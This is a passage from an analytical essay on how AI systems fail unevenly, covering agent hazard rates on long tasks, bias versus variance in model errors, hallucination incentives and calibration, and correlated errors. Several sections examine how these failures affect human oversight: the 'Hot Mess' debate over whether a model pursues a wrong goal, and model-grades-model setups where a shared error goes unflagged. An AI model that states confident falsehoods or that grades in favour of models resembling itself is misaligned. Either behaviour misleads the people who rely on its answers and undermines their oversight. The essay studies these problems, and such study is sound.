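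In this model, doubling the number of known answers halves the error, but users still face twice the error that the average gap suggests. Larger systems are therefore better but just as uneven. Users also benefit if they can see where the gaps are, because they can then rely on the system only near the known answers. That way, they can benefit even from a system that would be too risky to use blindly.

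The factor of two comes from counting gaps instead of tasks. A benchmark whose questions matched real use would give the right average, so Gans's warning applies best to tests that focus on what a system already does well. The model also assumes that new knowledge arrives at random, but developers who discover a large gap often try to fill it. Because the model doesn't account for how hard people find a task, it explains why users meet more errors than they expect but can't show whether those errors fall on easy tasks.

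### Do the gaps close?

Some gaps between human and AI performance close within months. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC grid puzzles, is a set of interactive games whose rules the player must discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The difference between the two scores suggests that some of the remaining failures came from the test setup rather than a missing ability.

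This public test had a published score, which gave developers a target. Rapid progress on it is therefore weaker evidence about gaps that nobody measures. Fixing a known weakness also removes a failure that people had learned to expect and leaves the ones they haven't found. Mineault and colleagues thought developers might soon fix the chess error, but argued that it would still be hard to predict what models fail at and why.

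People's knowledge of AI weaknesses also goes out of date. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy says that many people base their opinion of AI on silly mistakes by older, free models.

There is some evidence that as models improve, their remaining errors become easier to predict. The 43 Dutch puzzles that none of the three people solved made up 21.5% of the test. The published accuracies imply that rechecking only these puzzles would have covered 28% of the errors made by Gemma 3 27B (the best open model tested), 36% of GPT-4.1's and 53% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because a model that fails almost every puzzle can't concentrate its errors on the hard ones.

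Similarly, in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, a study from September 2026, the models answered nearly all the questions correctly, and their errors were concentrated in questions that required Bayesian probability or concerned changing scientific knowledge. An expert could reasonably expect both kinds of question to be difficult.

These results conflict with the 2024 finding that models had improved mainly on hard tasks. But they come from short questions with one right answer, which are the easiest kind to rank by difficulty. The chess error occurred in a longer task, where a model can do the hard part well and leave out a step so obvious that nobody would think to list it.

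### Human ability is uneven too

One reply is that human ability is just as jagged when judged by what is easy for a computer. People can recognise a friend in a crowd but can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, and even academic mathematicians often fail the Wason selection task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues define jaggedness relative to expectations based on human ability, so people will look smooth by that standard however uneven their abilities are.

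The reply is a good reason not to treat jaggedness as proof that a system lacks intelligence. It is less reassuring about safety, because the people who supervise AI systems base their expectations on a lifetime's experience of human unevenness. They would not be surprised, for example, if a brilliant surgeon were bad at bookkeeping.

People can also compensate for weaknesses they know about. Mineault and colleagues give the example of a student who puts off work, gets a bad grade and then tries harder. In their chess test, the coding agent Claude Code had loaded software that could check whether a position was legal, but kept producing faulty positions without running the check.

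Human weaknesses also change slowly, so what a supervisor learns about them stays useful for years, whereas AI weaknesses can disappear within months. In March 2026, AI systems could not work out unfamiliar games, but by November they could.

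## How do failures build up over long tasks?

Most of the tests described so far use short questions. But companies increasingly use AI agents, systems that work through a long job one action at a time, such as searching files, writing code and running it. An agent that rarely makes a mistake on a single step can still fail most of its long jobs. If each step has a probability p of going right, and one wrong step ruins the job, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. If p is 99%, an agent would complete about 90% of 10-step jobs, 37% of 100-step jobs and less than 1% of 500-step jobs.

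The same arithmetic applies to people. But people and agents may differ in how the hazard rate changes during a task. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given success so far. In this example it is always 1%. The rate would fall if the agent understood the job better as it went, and rise if early mistakes caused later ones.

### A half-life for AI agents

The main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times paid professionals on most of the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half its attempts.

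Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a person. Their success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and the half-life would be the 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

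If T is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives the length of task that the agent completes 80% of the time:

t/T = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

The same calculation gives a task length of about a seventh of the half-life for 90% success and about a seventieth for 99%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio of the two horizons is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.322 given the noise.

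Ord's tentative explanation was that a long task consists of many subtasks and that agents were poor at recovering from a failure in any one of them. People's success declined more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and still more than 20% at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would predict 0.4%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, but that halves the success rate each time the length doubles, whereas a constant hazard squares it.)

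### Do people recover better from mistakes?

Mineault and colleagues, who trace uneven AI abilities to gaps in training data, also compared the 80% and 50% horizons of later models. If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. A lower ratio suggests that the hazard falls as a task goes on. The ratio was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which fits a constant hazard. It was about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos, which METR added in May 2026, and 0.04 for people.

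The ratio stayed at about 0.2 while the 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, the longest that METR's tasks could reliably measure. Models therefore seem to have improved by making fewer errors throughout a task, with little difference in how the risk of error changes as the task goes on. Mineault and colleagues think people do better because they monitor their own progress and change course when something goes wrong, at least until they get bored or tired. They suggest that the additional training developers introduced with GPT-4 gave models some of this ability.

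The table shows what their fitted curves imply for three performers who each complete half the tasks of some given length.

| Task length, relative to the 50% length | Constant hazard | GPT-4 to Mythos | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 87% | 74% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 17% | 32% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 4% | 20% |

The human curve is better on long tasks but worse on short ones. Better recovery could explain only the first difference. People's success rate fell to 50% at a task length of about 90 minutes, so the curve implies that professionals fail a quarter of nine-minute tasks.

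The way the human figure was estimated probably explains part of this. Mineault and colleagues estimated the task length at which people succeed 80% of the time by fitting a curve to two points, 50% success at about 90 minutes and 20% at 16 hours, and extending it to tasks of under four minutes. METR's pay scheme also gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to another task. People can guess or give up on tasks of any length, so these failures flatten the human curve whether or not people are good at correcting mistakes.

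Combining people of different ability has a similar effect. Suppose half of a group have a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work, and the other half have a 10% chance. Overall, 50% of the group gets through the first hour. Most of the people left are the stronger workers, so 82% of those left get through the second hour. The group's hazard falls from 50% to 18%, although no individual's hazard has changed. Ord pointed this out in 2025 and noted that combining easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the curves for AI.

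A later analysis of METR's data found that every model's hazard rate appeared to fall as a task went on, which persuaded Ord to give up the constant-hazard account. Ord also warned in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability. Two types of curve fit the data about equally well, but one gives an estimate 20 times as long as the other's.

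### Evidence from repeated runs

Ord may have changed his mind too soon. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant or even a rising hazard, can produce the same curve. Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty for AI. METR reports that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, it would succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of them.

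Zhao therefore looked at how often an agent succeeds twice at the same task. If the hazard is constant, two successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a two-hour task. If the hazard falls, the second hour is safer than the first, so two successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a task longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, the equivalent task is shorter than two hours. This comparison still works when tasks vary in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

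For the typical leading model, the equivalent task was only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising hazard. No model showed clear evidence of a falling one. In the older of METR's two data sets, the evidence for a rising hazard was fairly consistent across all five leading models. In the newer one, that evidence disappeared when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured.

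The method also treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are harder for AI in other ways, the results would look the same as if agents became more likely to fail as they worked. Zhao's analysis is therefore a good reason to doubt that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but weaker evidence that they become more likely to fail.

Records of what agents do after a mistake are more direct evidence about recovery. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), SWE-agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4, eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits but with only 57.2% after a failed edit. The drop may be partly because hard tasks cause both the first failure and the next. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a collection of 2,518 runs on software, command-line and biology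 tasks, some of them 200 steps long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that agents in these runs often never recovered after going wrong once, and seldom noticed their own mistakes.

The same paper has a simple model of why this matters. At each step, an agent might have a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each uncorrected error might have a 5% chance per step of ruining the job. Over 100 steps, an agent that never corrected errors would finish about 11% of its jobs. With a 50% chance of correcting an error at each step, it would finish about 77%, and its hazard would level off almost immediately at about 0.3% per step. An agent can therefore be good at recovering and still have a nearly constant hazard, so the shape of a survival curve is a poor measure of recovery.

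### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Supervisors also need to know whether an agent that failed once would fail in the same way again. Statisticians divide error into bias, the part that is the same each time, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

Here error means the average squared distance from the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models each try four times:

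| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 12, 16, 12, 16 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 100% |

The first and last models have the same total error, but only the last would benefit from averaging its answers.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured the variance share in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which reason before they answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and answered questions about AI safety. For most of these evaluations, the researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question and used versions of the formula suited to multiple-choice answers or software tests.

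In every setting, the variance share was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models reason longer on hard questions, so difficulty might explain this. The researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were still less consistent. Longer reasoning may not cause the inconsistency, though, because allowing models more reasoning slightly reduced the variance share in every model except Sonnet 4.

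Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models got larger, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

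### Accidents or wrong goals?

Hägele and colleagues interpret the two parts of error, bias and variance, as two kinds of danger. A system dominated by bias would resemble one that consistently pursues a wrong goal, while one dominated by variance would cause something more like an industrial accident. In their summary, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

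This distinction affects which precedents are relevant. People have built safeguards from a long record of industrial accidents, but they have no such record of highly capable machines pursuing wrong goals. Some of those safeguards, such as repeating a measurement, work only against variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. Averaging also helps little when an agent's actions cannot be undone.

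However, high variance does not make an error human-like, because the measure shows only how much answers vary, not whether a person could have foreseen any of them. A bored human operator might also be caught reading poetry, but an equally inconsistent agent could make errors that no operator would.

RobertM's LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the variance share doesn't show how large the bias is. A model could make only tiny errors, nearly all of them due to variance, and still pursue a harmful goal competently. Bias can also come from a lack of ability. For example, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything has no variance, even though it isn't pursuing a goal.

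One of the researchers replied in the essay's comments that a high variance share is still reassuring, because any unintended goal would be less likely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time. Another agreed that some of the team's writing had overstated the implications, especially for AI far more capable than people, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. The team then revised its summary.

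*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of longer and shorter attempts. A long argument may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, the greater variety in the longer attempts comes from the questions and reveals little about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure groups together failures that need different remedies. For example, an agent that forgets a warning it read earlier needs a reminder, while one that never looked for the warning needs to learn when to check.

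The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. All the tasks with a measurable bias had a clearly defined right answer or target, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing in any important way. They expect that when training does reward the wrong thing, bias will dominate as models become more capable. Their results are weak evidence against the danger of wrong goals because the study largely left out one of the main ways such goals could arise.

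METR's data also suggest that many failures on long tasks are not random. In an analysis Zhao cites, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. METR's scores don't show whether an agent that always fails a task makes the same mistake each time, but running it again would seldom succeed.

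## Do AI systems show when they are out of their depth?

If an agent fails a task every time, running it again won't help, but a warning from the agent would. Image classifiers usually have no way to decline to label a picture. Language models can write "I don't know", but many rarely do.

### Two ways to be right about being wrong

Calibration is how closely the stated confidence in answers matches how often they are right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

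A well-calibrated system may still not show which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first reports 70% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check. The second reports 99% confidence on its 70 right answers and 90% on its 30 wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, but a supervisor who noticed the pattern could find every error.

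The second system is better at discrimination, the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first system scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second scores 1. Hou and colleagues tested 54 open models, whose stated confidence averaged 0.573 on this measure, compared with 0.714 for people.

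Supervisors need discrimination more than calibration. They can correct for a system that is always 20 points too confident, but no correction helps if its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

### Why a classifier can be sure about nonsense

An image classifier computes a score for each label it knows and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. With two labels, the formula is:

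P(cat) = e^(cat score) / (e^(cat score) + e^(dog score))

Only the difference between the two scores matters, as these made-up examples show.

| Picture | Cat score | Dog score | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear photograph of a cat | 8 | 2 | 99.8% |
| A blurred animal | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| An aeroplane | −7 | −10 | 95% |

Both scores for the aeroplane are very low, which might have signalled that it is neither animal, but the conversion discards that information. The classifier can indicate uncertainty between cat and dog, but it has no label for "neither".

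In many networks the difference between scores can also grow without limit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLUs, simple units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score changes at a constant rate. Multiplying all of a picture's pixel values by a larger and larger number moves the picture through these regions in a straight line. Because the line cannot re-enter a region it has left, and the number of regions is finite, the picture eventually stays in one region. From then on, the gap between one label's score and the others grows at a steady rate.

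If the cat and dog scores start level and the cat score gains 0.5 on the dog score with each step away from the training data, the probability the network assigns to "cat" rises from 62% after one step to 88% after four and 99.3% after ten.

Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so the proof does not directly cover ordinary pictures. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested a network they had trained on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of the same kinds, 80% on photographs of house numbers, which fit none of its labels, and 83% on random noise.

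The network's confidence fell on the house numbers, so it carried some information. Given one familiar photograph and one house number, the network was more confident about the familiar one 85% of the time. But a user who saw only the 80% confidence would have no reason to suspect the picture was the wrong kind altogether.

Hein and colleagues then trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all ten labels when given noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on the original task, but it stayed at 76% on photographs of other everyday objects. The training lowered the network's confidence on pictures that looked nothing like its training data, but not on ones that looked similar and belonged to none of its categories. The second kind is more likely in a clinic, where a scan of an unfamiliar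 disease still looks much like the scans used in training.

These networks were small and are now old, so we can infer little about current systems from the percentages. Hein and colleagues proved, however, that an older type of network, which scores an input by its distance from stored examples, has confidence that falls towards an even split between classes far from the training data. Confidence about nonsense therefore results from particular designs and training methods rather than from classification itself.

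### Why language models guess

Unlike a classifier that must choose a label, a language model can write "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation has two parts. The first concerns the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them in the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts the model has not seen from the share that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains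 no errors.

Developers could in principle remove these errors later by training the model to admit ignorance. The second part of the argument is that they often have not because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a small chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten well-known tests they looked at gave no credit for "I don't know".

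They propose that tests should subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, the penalty is t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 90%, that is 9 points:

| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −3.00 |
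| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Answering "I don't know" scores 0 under both systems. It is never the best choice when wrong answers carry no penalty, but the penalty makes it the best choice whenever the chance of being right is below 90%.

This makes confident falsehoods look less alien. Students bluff in exams for the same reason, and some national exams have subtracted points for wrong answers to discourage it. Kalai and colleagues think people learn to admit doubt outside school, where inventing an answer, such as someone's birthday, soon leads to embarrassment, while language models are in effect always taking an exam.

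The argument shows that an incentive to guess exists, but not how much of any model's behaviour it explains. Developers don't simply train their models on the published tests. Human raters may also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their ratings can learn to sound sure. Either cause could help explain why the larger models tested in 2024 avoided fewer questions than earlier ones.

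### How often current models decline

If guessing comes from incentives, models whose developers reward restraint should guess less. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that makes this visible. It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. It also has what the testers call a hallucination rate:

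wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate leaves out the questions a model answered correctly, so it shows what the model does when it doesn't have the correct answer. The figures below, from October and November 2026, come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and, for the two OpenAI models, from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

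| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Command A+ (Cohere) | 14% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |

Astra answered more of the questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain its guessing. Another leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, had a higher rate than Astra's 59%. It got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, which implies that it got 22% wrong, or about 69% of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

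A model can get a low rate simply by declining to answer, and one that declined every question would score 0%. The overall results are a better guide to whether restraint is worthwhile. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. When Carbon gave a full answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 would win by 9 points if only right answers counted, but Carbon wins by 8 when wrong answers are subtracted. This reversal illustrates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

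Rates have also changed quickly within companies. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025, and less than a year later Argon's was 4%. The testers replaced the question set in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy, so the older figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table. But that change is unlikely to explain a drop from 88% to 4%.

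The test has no human baseline, and it uses only short factual questions, where learning when to decline is easiest. Its score now counts towards a widely watched ranking of models, and developers may have trained specifically for this kind of question. Models did almost equally well on the published and unpublished questions, so they probably haven't just memorised the published ones, but they could still have learned a habit that applies only to quiz questions.

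### When the question calls for judgment

Predicting an experiment's result is a harder test, because it takes more than recalling a fact. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) collected 405 such questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025, too recent for the models to have learned the results. They gave the questions to 15 models without web access and to experts in the relevant subfields, three quarters of whom had doctorates.

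The models were about as accurate as the experts, getting between 14% and 26% of the questions right, compared with about 20% for the experts. On a scale of 1 to 5, both also rated their confidence and how feasible it was to predict the result without doing the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible, and it also rose with their confidence. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence or feasibility they reported.

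A laboratory could act on the experts' predictions, at least the ones they thought feasible, but would have no way to pick out the models' good ones. But the experts' advantage covers only a minority of questions. Their overall accuracy was 20%, so if they were right 80% of the time on the most feasible questions and at least 5% of the time on the rest, no more than about a fifth of their answers can have been to the most feasible questions.

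The models' results were flat even though there was a pattern to find. When Sehwag and colleagues sorted the questions by the experts' ratings, the models too were more accurate on those that experts considered feasible. The experts were therefore better than the models at judging when to trust the models' predictions. This is also a case of fairly good difficulty concordance, so a supervisor could use human judgment to decide which predictions to check.

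The newest models tested were from late 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is the model with the 88% rate on factual questions, so the results may not hold for models that have since learned to decline to answer.

### Experts are overconfident too

Human experts do not always recognize when they are out of their depth as well as those in SciPredict did. In a 2013 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Ashley Meyer and colleagues asked 118 doctors to diagnose patients from written case descriptions. The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right but only 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

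The SciPredict models look much less unusual beside these doctors. A supervisor who relied on the doctors' confidence would have accepted most of the wrong diagnoses. People's discrimination score of 0.714 also means that, ignoring ties, a person's wrong answer came with more confidence than a right one in almost three comparisons out of ten.

The contrast between the two groups of experts may come from the questions. Scientists know that many experiments have unpredictable results, and Sehwag and colleagues asked them directly whether a given experiment's result was predictable. A difficult medical case may look like a common illness, so nothing prompts the doctor to doubt the diagnosis. People can also show doubt without being asked for a rating, by ordering another test or calling a colleague. But Meyer and colleagues found that doctors requested fewer additional tests when they were more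 confident, so overconfidence may suppress this kind of warning too.

A fair comparison therefore treats both human and model confidence as unreliable signals. Human confidence is usually informative but sometimes nearly useless. In these tests, the confidence that models state in words has been a weaker signal on average, and people's ratings of their own confidence would not suggest the large differences found between models.

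### What the words leave out

Models often contain better information about their errors than their answers express. As it writes, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where these probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but matched it less closely afterwards. Training a model to predict text pushes its probabilities towards accuracy, because exaggerated ones make its predictions worse. Later training rewards the answer instead, which weakens this pressure.

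Hou and colleagues found a similar gap between words and probabilities in the open models. The models' stated confidence was worse than people's at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the probabilities they assigned to their answers were about as good at this as people's confidence. In another task, models could bet high or low on each answer, and 37 of the 54 always made the same bet, including some that answered accurately. So much of the failure was in reporting doubt, since the models had the information needed to report it.

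Many companies that sell access to models don't reveal the probabilities to users, as Sehwag and colleagues note. The probabilities also apply to individual pieces of text, and a long answer may contain a false claim in which no single word is improbable.

Repeating the question is a cruder method that anyone can use. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave were a clear sign that it was guessing, although each answer looked confident on its own. But like averaging, repetition works only on errors that vary between attempts.

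### Built in or trained in?

Kalai and colleagues argue that confident falsehoods are unavoidable only in base models, which have learned to predict text but had no further training. Their counterexample is a system that answers from a stored list or a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never make anything up, but it would be of little use. The harder question was whether a capable model could also admit when it didn't know the answer.

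For factual questions, the 2026 results suggest that whether a model admits ignorance depends mostly on what developers reward. Gemini 4 Carbon declined most of the questions it could not answer and still had the best net score on the test. OpenAI nearly halved the rate at which its models failed to decline such questions in one generation, without losing accuracy. Models built on broadly the same principles differ on this rate by more than 50 percentage points, which would not happen if failing to admit ignorance were inherent in them.

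There is much less evidence that training can make models warn of other kinds of error. Hein and colleagues' network learned to give low confidence to noise and house numbers, but not to unfamiliar objects that resembled its training pictures. A model can also decline to answer only if it detects that something is missing. The chatbots that recommended walking to the car wash were not missing a fact, and the coding models that filled a chess app with impossible positions were not answering a question to which they could have said "I don't know." People's slips also come without warning. A low hallucination rate is therefore a good reason to trust a model when it states a fact, but little reason to expect it to speak up when it has overlooked something.

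## Do AI systems fail together, and do they fail where people fail?

If a system gives no warning of its errors, something else has to catch them. Hospitals and courts rely on second opinions, and developers increasingly use one AI model to check another. A second opinion helps only if the second reviewer is often right where the first is wrong.

Suppose three reviewers are each wrong on 10% of cases and the majority decides. If they err independently, the chance of a wrong majority is the chance that exactly two are wrong plus the chance that all three are:

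3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three reviewers each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. The table shows results between these extremes. It assumes that the reviewers give one shared verdict on some fraction of cases and judge the rest independently. That fraction is the correlation between their errors.

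| Correlation between errors | Wrong majority, 3 reviewers | Wrong majority, 15 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.2 | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.8 | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Adding reviewers reduces only the independent part of the error. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of reviewers can bring the error rate below 5%.

### Shared mistakes among models

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another, each with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%.

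Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have announced no connection between the two models.

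Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, in a study of 130 models. They extended error consistency to account for which wrong answer a model prefers and how much probability it gives each option, then compared models of similar accuracy from different developers. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so the difficulty of the questions that accurate models still get wrong explains little of the trend.

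More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help.

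That conclusion is too strong. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, so the vote did much better than a typical model and would help someone who didn't know in advance which model was best. But if 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. Shared errors therefore eliminated more than half of the accuracy the vote could have gained.

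Manrique and colleagues also point out that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and infer that the models collectively have the knowledge. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Some shared "errors" are also faults in the test. Of the ten hardest Colombian questions, two depended on a document the models had not seen and one on a court ruling issued after their training. Another had an answer option that contradicted itself ("thirty percent (10%)"). As models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of the questions they still get wrong, which could explain part of the trend Goel and colleagues found.

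### When one model grades another

Shared errors are especially harmful when developers use one model to grade another. If the grader would have given the same wrong answer, it marks that answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues found that all nine graders they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, ranked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B above the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. It judged the Qwen model right on 71% of questions and the Llama model right on 67%, although they had scored 41% and 51% respectively on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

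Models that judge similarly can also affect people who never chose to use one. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a model picked at random. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants at random. But all the employers were filling the same job, so the 20% may include applicants the models correctly judged unsuitable as well as applicants they misjudged in the same way.

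### Are human experts more independent?

None of these studies shows whether models make the same mistakes more often than people do. Test writers make wrong options tempting, so people who get a question wrong may also pick the same wrong answer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) concludes that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro amount to "a single oracle with noise". The three models estimated the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes had already been decided, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro puts the usual correlation between people's errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

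Spiro took the human figure from a 2014 paper by Albert Mannes and colleagues. Other evidence suggests it is far too low for some experts. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, analysed forecasts that professional economists made for a quarterly US survey between 1968 and 2023. The economists' errors had correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. The models' correlation of 0.77 falls between those two ranges.

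Diebold and colleagues also show how much averaging can help. If k forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, the squared error of their average, as a fraction of a single forecast's, is:

(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Averaging five independent forecasts would cut squared error by 80% compared with a single forecast. Averaging the economists' forecasts for one quarter ahead cut it by only 16% for growth and 34% for inflation. Five to ten forecasters gave most of the benefit.

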